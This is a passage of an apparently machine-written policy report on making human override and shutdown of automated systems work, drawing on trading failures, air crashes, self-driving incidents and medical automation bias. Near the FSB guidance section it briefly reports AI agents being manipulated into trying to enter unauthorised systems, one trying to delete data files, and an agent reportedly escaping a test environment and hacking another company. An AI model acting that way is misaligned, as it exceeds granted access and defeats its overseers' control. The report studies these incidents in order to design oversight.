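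| Payments above €50,000 | 1% | 200 | 2 |

These figures assume that payments arrive evenly. Six reviewers can approve 180 payments an hour. If 300 of the day's 1,000 large payments arrive in the hour before a deadline, 120 will miss it, the last by forty minutes. The bank could bring in four more reviewers for that hour, or accept that some payments will go out the next day. It should not expect the six to work faster, since two minutes is barely enough to compare an invoice with the recipient's account details.

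With a €10,000 threshold, 19,000 payments a day go out without review. A faulty agent could send €990,000 without approval by making 100 payments of €9,900. The same problem arises when a blocked share order is split into smaller ones, and the bank can deal with it by also limiting the total that the agent pays in an hour or to any one recipient. AI agents have sometimes exceeded their limits, so the payment system should enforce these limits independently of the agent.

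A threshold in euros also measures harm from the bank's point of view. Sending €900 to the wrong account is a small error for a bank, but it could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. For payments to individuals, the bank might do better to review any payment, whatever its size, that is unusual for that person, such as a first payment to a new account.

### Stopping halfway

A kill function cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not reverse completed trades, so a firm can still lose money even if it stops its system in time. When Knight finally stopped sending orders, it still had positions worth billions of dollars and could lose more if prices moved against it before it closed them.

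Stopping an agent between two steps of a task can also leave a firm exposed. Suppose a trading agent has to buy €10 million of shares and then sell futures to protect the firm against a fall. If someone stops the agent after the purchase, the firm owns the shares without the protection. A 4% fall, like the one in May 2022, would cost it €400,000, even if the agent had been working properly.

If the bank stops the plumber's loan agent after it has sent the instruction to pay €15,000 but before it receives confirmation, staff may not know whether the money has gone. The plumber could receive €30,000 if the agent restarts and tries again, or nothing if staff wrongly assume that the first payment went through. The bank can prevent the double payment by giving each payment a unique reference and having its payment system reject a second copy. Getting money back is much harder, since an instant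 payment in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds.

Staff can tell an agent to finish its current transaction and start no new ones, or they can freeze it immediately. Letting it finish leaves less to clean up, but freezing it is safer if the current transaction may be the faulty one. Someone then has to complete or reverse whatever the agent left unfinished.

EU trading rules require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. The firm must test these arrangements every year. A similar test for a payment agent could involve stopping it at a random point and timing how long staff take to find out which payments have gone out.

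### Who sets the limits and who restarts the system

Only automatic limits are fast enough for the first seconds of a fast failure. Knight's staff saw the problem but took most of an hour to stop it, and the Citigroup trader could prevent a much larger sale only because the algorithm was selling slowly.

However, people choose the limits, and bad choices are part of the reason the automatic controls did not work better. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake two years later. With the old limit, Citigroup would have sold less. Traders have a reason to prefer loose limits, and ESMA expects risk managers and compliance staff to help set them.

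Choosing a good limit is also difficult. After the incident, Citigroup's London desk adopted a $4 billion hard block on the total value of an order. An order for $3.5 billion, sixty times what the trader wanted to sell, would be under that limit, though one of the other blocks might catch it. A much lower limit would stop more mistakes but also more legitimate trades. No limit on size will catch a payment of the right amount to the wrong supplier, though an employee who knows the supplier might notice the mistake.

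False alarms are worth tolerating when failures are this expensive. If an unnecessary halt cost Knight $100,000, stopping the real failure one minute earlier would have saved enough to cover about a hundred such halts.

People have more time to help once the system has stopped. CME Group's pause in 2010 ended automatically, which suits an exchange because other traders can use the time to place new orders. But a pause doesn't fix a faulty program, and Knight's would have resumed buying and selling as soon as it ended. The EU rules therefore require firms to limit how many times a strategy can run. When it reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Software can then stop the trading in a fraction of a second, which leaves the employee time to find out what went wrong, even if that takes an hour.

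This works only if the employee investigates. At Citigroup, staff could release suspended orders to the market. If they had released the 242 orders as readily as the trader dismissed the warnings, the algorithm would have resumed selling another $163 billion of shares.

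## Whether human takeover works in aviation, driving and medicine

A trading firm can switch off its system and then spend an hour finding out what went wrong, but a pilot has to keep flying the plane while doing so. A driver who takes over from a car's automatic steering has to steer at once. Medicine is closer to lending, because a doctor usually has time to disagree with a computer but may not notice any reason to.

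### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. A single sensor could activate it. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, false readings activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

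Pilots could override MCAS by pressing switches on the control wheel to reverse the movement of the tail, or by using two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved it. The first method might work only briefly, because MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully reverse the last few pushes.

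Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with different pilots. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and gave instructions that led the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. It probably helped that this pilot was not also flying the aircraft. The captain later reported the warning messages but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

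When Boeing assessed the risk from MCAS, it assumed that pilots would respond to a fault immediately. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which of these problems to deal with first.

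Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the regulator or its customers about this.

Before the second crash, the US regulator had ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. This was not enough because MCAS had already put the aircraft so badly out of balance that they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time.

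Boeing's redesign relied less on the pilots. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

### A rule for when the controller and the machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and issues spoken instructions to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

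An air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. At about the same time, the plane's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told its crew to climb. The cockpit transcript in the German accident investigators' report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records the crew's confusion. One crew member said "It says climb", and another said that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the 757's crew followed TCAS, which had told them to descend. The two aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

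Following either instruction could have saved the Tupolev if the 757 had cooperated. The controller did not know which TCAS instructions the crews had received, and the Tupolev's crew did not know that the 757 was descending on TCAS's advice. A crew that weighed both instructions and chose the more convincing one would still have been guessing what the other crew would do. A fixed rule removes that guesswork, even if the controller's advice would sometimes have been better.

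US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, but international rules did not cover the question, according to Albright, who runs a website on flying. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised the international rules as ambiguous. There had been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by 35 feet.

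The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. They can still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, such as one to descend into a mountain. TCAS instructions therefore take priority over the controller's, but only for the few seconds in which the system's information is better.

### When the aircraft takes over from the pilot

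Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, which keeps false alarms rare.

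During a training flight over Arizona, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the jet dived faster than the speed of sound. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not take over. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student came round in time to fly home.

Like MCAS, the system moves the aircraft without the pilot's approval. However, pilots know about it and can cancel it, and it acts briefly instead of repeating the same push for minutes. The decision to intervene is also easier, since a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into the ground. A bank's hard block on a $444 billion order is similar, because no trader on that desk could have had a good reason to send one.

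### Seconds at the wheel

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later worked out how much time the software and the safety driver each had to react.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, but the software classified her as a vehicle |
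| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software recognised the danger, but began a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms |
| About 1 | The driver, who had been looking down, looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alarm and began to slow |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

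The alarm gave the driver a fifth of a second, which was too little time to react. But the investigators also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The driver failed at a job that Uber had made harder several months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

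Drivers differ greatly in how long they need to take over from a car that is driving itself. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and were quicker if they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment. When Eriksson and Stanton gave drivers in a simulator no reason to hurry, the slowest took 25.7 seconds.

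At 110 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres if the driver needs 2.7 seconds to take the wheel, and almost 800 metres if the driver needs 25.7. Steering steadily again takes longer. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that it took drivers 35 to 40 seconds.

A system that gave every driver the average time would therefore give many of them too little. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that steer themselves on motorways, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after signalling the driver to take over. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.

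### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, so their operators do not rely on fast human takeover. At Waymo, the largest US operator, remote staff respond to a car's requests for guidance, such as how to get round a blocked lane, while the car does the driving. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This can work because a car that needs guidance can usually slow down or stop while it waits.

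The arrangement came under strain in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and stationary cars added to the congestion. The reviewers in the payments example have the same problem when a third of the day's large payments arrive in one hour.

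Stopping is not always safe either. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision. A person who had seen the accident would have known to leave the car where it was.

### Doctors who follow the machine

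Doctors reading scans have more time than pilots or drivers, so we can learn more from their mistakes about how people judge a machine's advice. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for torn ligaments on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomly chose which reading came first.

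With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those 290 mistakes (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI and was wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias. The AI also corrected 833 mistakes, about six times as many.

The 45.5% figure is high partly because the AI had removed so many of the other mistakes. A better measure of whether people can override an AI is how often they give in when it is wrong and they would have been right. In this study, they gave in in about one in four such cases. A few clinicians might have changed their minds on a second reading anyway, but clinicians rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was correct.

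The AI was right in about 91% of the readings, and the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. The clinicians also saw each patient's medical history, which may have helped them spot the AI's mistakes. The results could be different in a busy hospital, where clinicians have less time and their decisions have real consequences.

The researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely completely on the AI, shown them examples of its mistakes, and displayed its confidence next to each diagnosis. Some clinicians, including specialists, still followed its wrong diagnoses. In interviews afterwards, all of those asked denied that it had misled them. A bank therefore can't find out by asking its officers whether they defer to the score.

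One remedy is to hide the AI's advice where it is most likely to mislead. The researchers estimated, from a simulation alone, that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), found that hiding poor predictions was most useful when the human was better than the model, and that showing all predictions was preferable when the model was better.

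### Whether skill fades

Doctors who use AI every day might also get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight growths in the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

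The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects a real loss of skill, trials that compare days with AI to days without it could overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors would be doing worse than usual on the days without it.

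But the study compared two periods instead of randomly choosing which doctors would use AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

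A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had AI, but showed no clear benefit afterwards.

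The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out the Polish result. The two teams used different AI systems and measured different things, and doctors could lose the ability to spot very small growths while still finding larger ones. Both studies also followed doctors who had learned to work without AI, so neither can show what will happen to doctors who have always had it.

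### Shutting down AI in critical infrastructure

An operator of a power grid or water supply can't simply switch off the AI that helps run it, because people still need electricity and water. The EU AI Act classes AI safety components in these services as high-risk, so its rule on stop controls will cover them. At a water plant, halting the AI in a safe state could mean returning the pumps to a simpler controller or to staff who can run them by hand.

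Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, is weaker than its reputation as a "kill switch" law suggests. The original bill required operators to be able to disable an AI that controlled critical infrastructure and return to human control, but the final version requires them only to adopt a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A last-resort power to shut AI down, proposed in the UK in 2026, would be safe only if operators kept the means to run services without AI. Otherwise, switching off an AI could do more harm than the AI itself.

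Governments have made their firmest promises to keep humans in control where nuclear weapons are concerned. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These political commitments involve no inspections and do not guarantee that a leader will have time to question a warning from a machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to decide whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real. He correctly judged that it was false, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles.

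### Which conditions finance shares

These cases suggest that to take over successfully, a person needs enough time, a clear signal that something is wrong, recent practice, a safe state to fall back to, and a rule for who prevails in a conflict. Finance meets some of these conditions more easily than aviation does.

| Condition | Lending | Trading | Payments by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually hours or days | Often seconds, so automatic limits must act first | Enough if the bank holds the payment before sending it |
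| Clear signal | Weak, because a wrong score looks like any other | Good if staff can see positions next to their limits | Good for an unusual amount, weak for a plausible but wrong account |
| Practice | Officers practise daily, but may see only difficult files | Staff rarely stop a live system, so they need drills | Reviewers practise approving more than stopping |
| Safe state | The application can wait, at a cost to the applicant | Staff can block new orders, but existing positions can still lose money | The bank can hold a payment until its deadline |
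| Rule on who prevails | The bank can decide when officers may overrule the score | A hard block prevails over the trader | The payment system's limits should prevail over the agent |

Of these fields, lending gives people the most time to step in but the weakest sign that the AI is wrong. If a loan officer wrongly rejects the plumber because of a score of 580, no alarm sounds, and the bank never sees the repayments the plumber would have made. This makes the knee study a closer comparison than the air crashes. More time would help the officer only if something on the screen or in the file gave a reason to doubt the score.

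When a person and a machine disagree, trading and payments have an advantage over flying because a transaction can usually wait. The crews over Überlingen could not stop, so each needed to know which instruction to follow. A payments team can usually adopt a simpler rule and hold any payment that either the employee or the software flags. An unnecessary delay does some harm, but much less than sending €15,000 to a thief.

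This rule does not suit the loan decision itself. If the bank refused every application that either the officer or the model rejected, the model's rejection would be final, even if the officer knew about the plumber's broken wrist. The bank has to decide in advance which facts allow an officer to lend against the score.

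## How a financial firm can build an override that works

A bank should settle several things before its model goes live, including which facts allow an officer to lend despite the model's score. The nearest thing to an official template is the tenth practice in the Financial Stability Board's guidance, which recommends human oversight suited to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use of AI. It lists many useful measures, but a firm has to work out their order. A firm can sensibly start with the harm each decision can do, because a bank can't decide who should approve a payment until it knows how quickly a bad one can no longer be reversed.

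### What changed between June and October

The final guidance of 15 October added the risk-based triggers for human approval of agents' actions, and calls for closer oversight of riskier uses. A payment above a set value is the obvious trigger, but a new recipient or a request outside the agent's usual task could also trigger approval.

An AI agent told to clear a backlog of loans might skip the identity checks, which an employee would know not to do. This is a weakness of the comparison with "synthetic employees", which the board dropped. The comparison had some appeal because employees have managers and limited permissions, but a bank can apply both to agents without it. The June draft separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires.

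Two incidents help explain the stricter tone and are reasons to enforce an agent's limits outside the agent. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

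### Sorting decisions by harm

The plumber's bank could sort its decisions as follows.

| Decision | Likely harm if wrong | Speed | Can the bank undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers a question | One customer is misled | Seconds | Usually, with a correction | Staff step in after an alert |
| The model scores an application | The applicant loses a loan, or the bank loses €9,000 | Hours or days | Often, if the applicant appeals in time | An officer decides, and the applicant can appeal |
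| The agent pays out a loan | A thief receives €15,000 | Seconds | Rarely | Automatic limits, with human approval when a trigger applies |
| Staff change the model or the cut-off | Thousands of decisions are wrong | Weeks | Partly | Senior managers approve the change and can restore the old version |

If the system works too fast for a person to step in after it has acted, and the bank can't undo the result, the check has to happen beforehand.

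The lending department should not make the final decision on these ratings, because a low rating saves it work. Someone in the risk team could confirm them and review them whenever the bank expands what a system is allowed to do. For example, raising an agent's payment limit from €20,000 to €200,000 puts it in a different class.

### Who may overrule and who may stop

Different people should have the power to overrule a single loan decision and to stop the whole model. A loan officer needs to be able to lend to applicants who score below 600, within written limits. Anyone on duty in the payments team should be able to halt the agent, but only a named manager, with the risk team's agreement, should be able to restart it. Restarting should be harder because a needless halt usually does much less harm than a premature restart.

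The Financial Stability Board recommends that a system's designers not be the staff who monitor it, and that firms document who is responsible at each stage. The document should also name deputies to cover absences. At Citigroup in 2022, the team that normally watched the orders was on leave.

Dual authorisation of large payments works best when the two people check independently. If each catches 70% of wrong payments, 9% get past both. But if the second person assumes the first was careful, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, 24% get through. The bank can keep the checks independent by hiding the first person's answer from the second, or by having one person phone the recipient while the other compares the payment with the contract.

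The draft also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make each payment. That is a sensible way to launch the loan agent. After some months without errors, the bank could let a separate program release routine payments that meet fixed conditions, still without giving the agent a password to the payment system.

### Information and time

An officer can't correct a score without seeing what went into it. The screen should show the figures the model used next to their source documents, along with the factors that lowered the score most. The Financial Stability Board also mentions confidence scores, and systems that request human help in specified situations. A bank that buys its model should ask for these features before signing, and find out whether anyone at the supplier checks updates before they reach the bank.

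Time is harder to find, but a bank can divide it better among files. Suppose the plumber's bank has ten officers who each handle 40 files a day, with 12 minutes per file. If they spend 40 minutes on each of the day's 60 hardest files, they still have about seven minutes for each of the other 340.

The bank then has to pick the right 60 files. It should include some with scores near the cut-off, but a serious data error could push a good applicant's score far below it. The bank should therefore add files in which the applicant has explained something the model can't read, and files on which a second, simpler model disagrees with the first.

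### Rewards and records

The Financial Stability Board suggests countering automation bias with performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Repayment alone is a poor measure of quality, because a borrower can fall ill and default even when the loan officer decided carefully. A senior colleague could grade a random sample of each officer's files on what the officer knew at the time, without seeing how the loans turned out. The sample has to include cases where the officer agreed with the model, because otherwise agreeing would be the safest way to avoid criticism.

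The bank's log has to include cases where the officer agreed with the score, because the bank can't calculate an override rate from the overrides alone. For each file, the log should record the score, the officer's decision, the new fact or judgement behind any difference, and later the repayments. The board's draft recommends studying patterns in the overrides and using them to improve both the AI and the review process.

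An agent needs a longer log. The draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and what it counted as success. An agent that opens the records of customers who have not applied for a loan may be exceeding its task, even if every payment is correct. Staff should put more weight on the record of what the agent opened, changed and sent than on its written reasoning, because a fluent explanation isn't proof of why it acted.

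### A fallback and a rehearsed stop

Staff will hesitate to stop a system if stopping it means turning customers away. If an officer needs 45 minutes to assess a loan without a score, the ten officers can handle about 107 files a day instead of 400. After five days without the model, nearly 1,500 applicants would be waiting.

An older points table could keep most of the service running. It would probably be less accurate, but staff would understand it. Running it alongside the new model would also give the firm a second opinion to help pick out difficult files. The Financial Stability Board notes that the comparison is most useful when the two models use different data or methods. In one of its case studies, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business but kept using the existing model because the new one did not consistently outperform it.

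A full stop may also be more than the problem requires. For the loan agent, the stages of a graduated shutdown might be:

1. The agent pays routine loans within its limits.
2. The agent prepares payments, and staff release every one.
3. The agent can read files but cannot prepare payments.
4. The bank switches the agent off and cancels its access to every system.

A rise in mismatched account names could move the agent to stage 2 automatically, and a duplicate payment could move it to stage 3. Only a person should move it back up.

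The unannounced drills proposed earlier should test all of this, including the fallback. The bank can run them by injecting a fault into a copy of the system. If staff notice the fault within two minutes but take another twenty to find someone to authorise the stop, the bank knows it needs to fix the authorisation step. It should hold some drills when the usual manager is away.

### A test with planted errors

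The board tells firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, but lets the firms choose how. One of the more direct ways is planting errors and seeing whether the overseers catch them.

Suppose a small team outside the lending department alters 20 of the month's 8,000 applications. In one, the officer sees a score based on a monthly income of €420, while the tax return in the file supports €4,200. In another, the team sets the score too high, since officers who check only refusals would miss that kind of mistake. The team corrects each file before any decision reaches the customer. It also picks 20 similar, unaltered files for comparison, since an officer who questioned every score would catch every planted error.

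The officers question 14 of the 20 altered scores and one of the 20 unaltered ones, so they are clearly doing more than guessing. But 20 altered scores is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 48% to 85%.

That range is too wide for many decisions. If 1% of the month's scores contain errors like these, 80 files are affected. A 70% catch rate would leave 24 of them uncorrected, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 42. If the bank had set a pass mark of 80% before the test, it could not tell whether its officers had passed.

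After ten months at the same rate, the officers would have caught 140 of 200, and the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%. The bank would then know that the officers fall short of 80%. It could get an answer within a week by giving them 200 altered files from past years, but they would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual. Running the quick test first and the hidden one afterwards would show how much difference knowing about the test makes.

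The bank can learn very little about individual officers from the results. Each officer gets about two planted errors a month, and an officer who catches 70% of them will miss both 9% of the time. Among ten such officers, about one a month will miss both by chance, so the bank should not use a single month's results to discipline anyone.

Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers can spot a wrong income figure fairly easily, but when they check one file at a time, it is much harder for them to catch a model that reads every figure correctly and gives too much weight to gaps in employment.

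### Reading the override rate

The override rate becomes informative when a bank reads it together with the planted errors and the repayments.

| What the bank sees | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, and officers catch most planted errors | The model is good and officers are checking it | Carry on, and keep testing |
| Few overrides, and officers miss most planted errors | Officers are rubber-stamping | Change the workload, the screen or the incentives |
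| Many overrides, and enough of the borrowers repay to make them profitable | Officers know things that the model doesn't | Give the model that information, or give officers more discretion |
| Many overrides, and too many of the borrowers default | Officers distrust the model or favour some applicants | Narrow the permitted reasons and retrain officers |

The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating cases where people always approve an agent's recommendations and cases where they override so many that the agent seems to be at fault.

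Repayment results take years, and refused applicants never produce any, so the bank also needs quicker checks. It can have a second officer assess a random sample of files without seeing the score or the first decision. It can also check how long officers spend on each file, whether they open the documents, and whether they paste the same reason into every record. These signs are better at exposing bad reviews than at confirming good ones, because an officer who approves a file in 20 seconds has not read the tax return, but one who keeps it open for twelve minutes may not have read it either.

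### What the industry objected to

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses to the consultation. Many came from banks, trade associations and technology suppliers. GFMA (2026), which represents capital-markets firms in Europe, Asia and North America, broadly supported the draft but wanted several changes.

It asked the board not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that automated alerts and independent testing may work better for low-risk internal tools than a manual review that adds nothing. That is a fair point about software that summarises meetings, but a weaker one about decisions that affect customers, because an automated check would have no more information about the plumber's wrist than the model did. The final practice still calls for human supervision in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each application.

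GFMA also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, rather than by whether a review step formally exists. Green makes much the same argument about government algorithms. A bank that accepts it has more work to do, because it has to measure what its reviewers catch. GFMA also said that approval before launch is not enough for agents, whose abilities can change afterwards, and asked the board to cover continuous monitoring.

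The association opposed calling AI agents "synthetic employees" and warned against settling on technical methods too early. The board's stricter advice is compatible with that warning, because a rule requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts will still make sense when the technology changes.

The complaint about suppliers is harder to answer. Most large language models that financial firms use come from a few companies. These companies do not share their training data or testing methods, and a bank may have too little bargaining power to demand them. GFMA wants suppliers to provide standard documents on their models and promptly report important changes. Until they do, a bank can still test the model on its own past loan applications and decline to use it for lending if the tests leave too much doubt.

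In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance welcomed the board's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. A bank that holds every payment for review because it distrusts its fraud model may lose more to delay than it saves. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) urged the board to promote harmonised rules across countries. The practices remain voluntary, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expected them to influence supervisors, so a large bank would be unwise to ignore them.

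### Supervisors in the UK, Singapore and the United States

British supervisors rely mainly on existing rules. The FCA uses rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers answerable for their areas. Jessica Rusu of the FCA told a parliamentary committee that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* reports that the FCA repeated this in June 2026. The PRA's 2023 model-risk principles add independent validation and limits on the use of weak models, but apply only to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements.

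The British approach makes it clear who is responsible for a bad model, but it gives less guidance on what a good review looks like. The FCA has tried to fill that gap, partly through its AI Live Testing programme. Under the plans in FCA (2025), two groups of roughly five to ten firms would take part. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from that programme.

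The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone further towards rules written for AI. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines under which all financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The reliance rating is especially useful for designing an override, because a score that settles a decision needs much stronger checks than one an officer only glances at, even if both come from the same model. Singapore's 2018 principles also call for ways for customers to appeal against AI-driven decisions.

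American bank supervisors address the subject through model risk, meaning losses from wrong or misused models. In their 2011 guidance, they asked banks for "effective challenge" by people with the incentives, competence and influence to change a model, which closely match the board's incentive, ability and authority. On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced that guidance with a revision that excludes generative and agentic AI. If the plumber's bank were American, the revised guidance would cover its scoring model but not its payout agent, even though the agent can do harm faster. The bank's general duties to manage risk would still apply.

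One design could satisfy supervisors in all three countries with some changes to the paperwork. A British supervisor would probably first ask which executive is responsible, a Singaporean one how the bank rated the system, and an American one who had challenged the model.

### The plumber's loan, from application to appeal

When the plumber applies for €15,000, the new model gives a score of 580, but the bank's older points table narrowly recommends approval. The disagreement puts the file among the day's 60 difficult ones. The officer's screen shows that two months without income lowered the score by 45 points, so the officer phones the plumber to ask about those months.

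The plumber explains the broken wrist and sends a doctor's letter. The bank's written policy allows an officer to lend to applicants with scores as low as 560 if a documented, temporary problem caused the gap and the applicant has since worked steadily for six months. The plumber qualifies, so the officer approves the loan and records the reason. A colleague may later grade the decision without knowing whether the plumber repaid.

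The agent may arrange loans of up to €20,000 without approval, but an hour before the payout somebody changes the account number. This triggers a human check. An employee calls the plumber on the number already in the file, not the one in the new message, learns that the plumber has switched banks, and releases the payment.

If the officer skips the call and refuses the loan, the plumber has to rely on the refusal letter. The letter explains that a model helped assess the application, how far the gap in income lowered the score, and that the plumber can send new evidence and ask for a person to review the decision. The bank could offer this explanation and review to every applicant, whether or not local law requires it.

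A second officer, who has not seen the first officer's conclusion, reads the file and the doctor's letter within five working days, while the van is still for sale. This officer has the power to approve the loan and does so. The bank logs the reversal and checks whether the first officer had enough time to review the file.

The bank should also count how many appeals about gaps in income succeed. If a large share do, other applicants with equally good explanations have probably accepted their refusals without appealing. The bank could write to those it refused recently to offer them a review, and add a question to the application form asking why any gap occurred.

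## The case for telling people they are dealing with AI

The plumber may need to know about the scoring model to appeal, but the notice at the top of the bank's chat is harder to justify. A general rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI needs a reason that applies even if the chatbot answers every question correctly. Several people tried to give one before chatbots could fool many of their users.

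### Red flags and counterfeit people

A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a similar warning for AI. Designers would have to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems would have to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Walsh wanted this to apply between machines too, so that a bot buying a car for its owner could distinguish a human seller from another machine.

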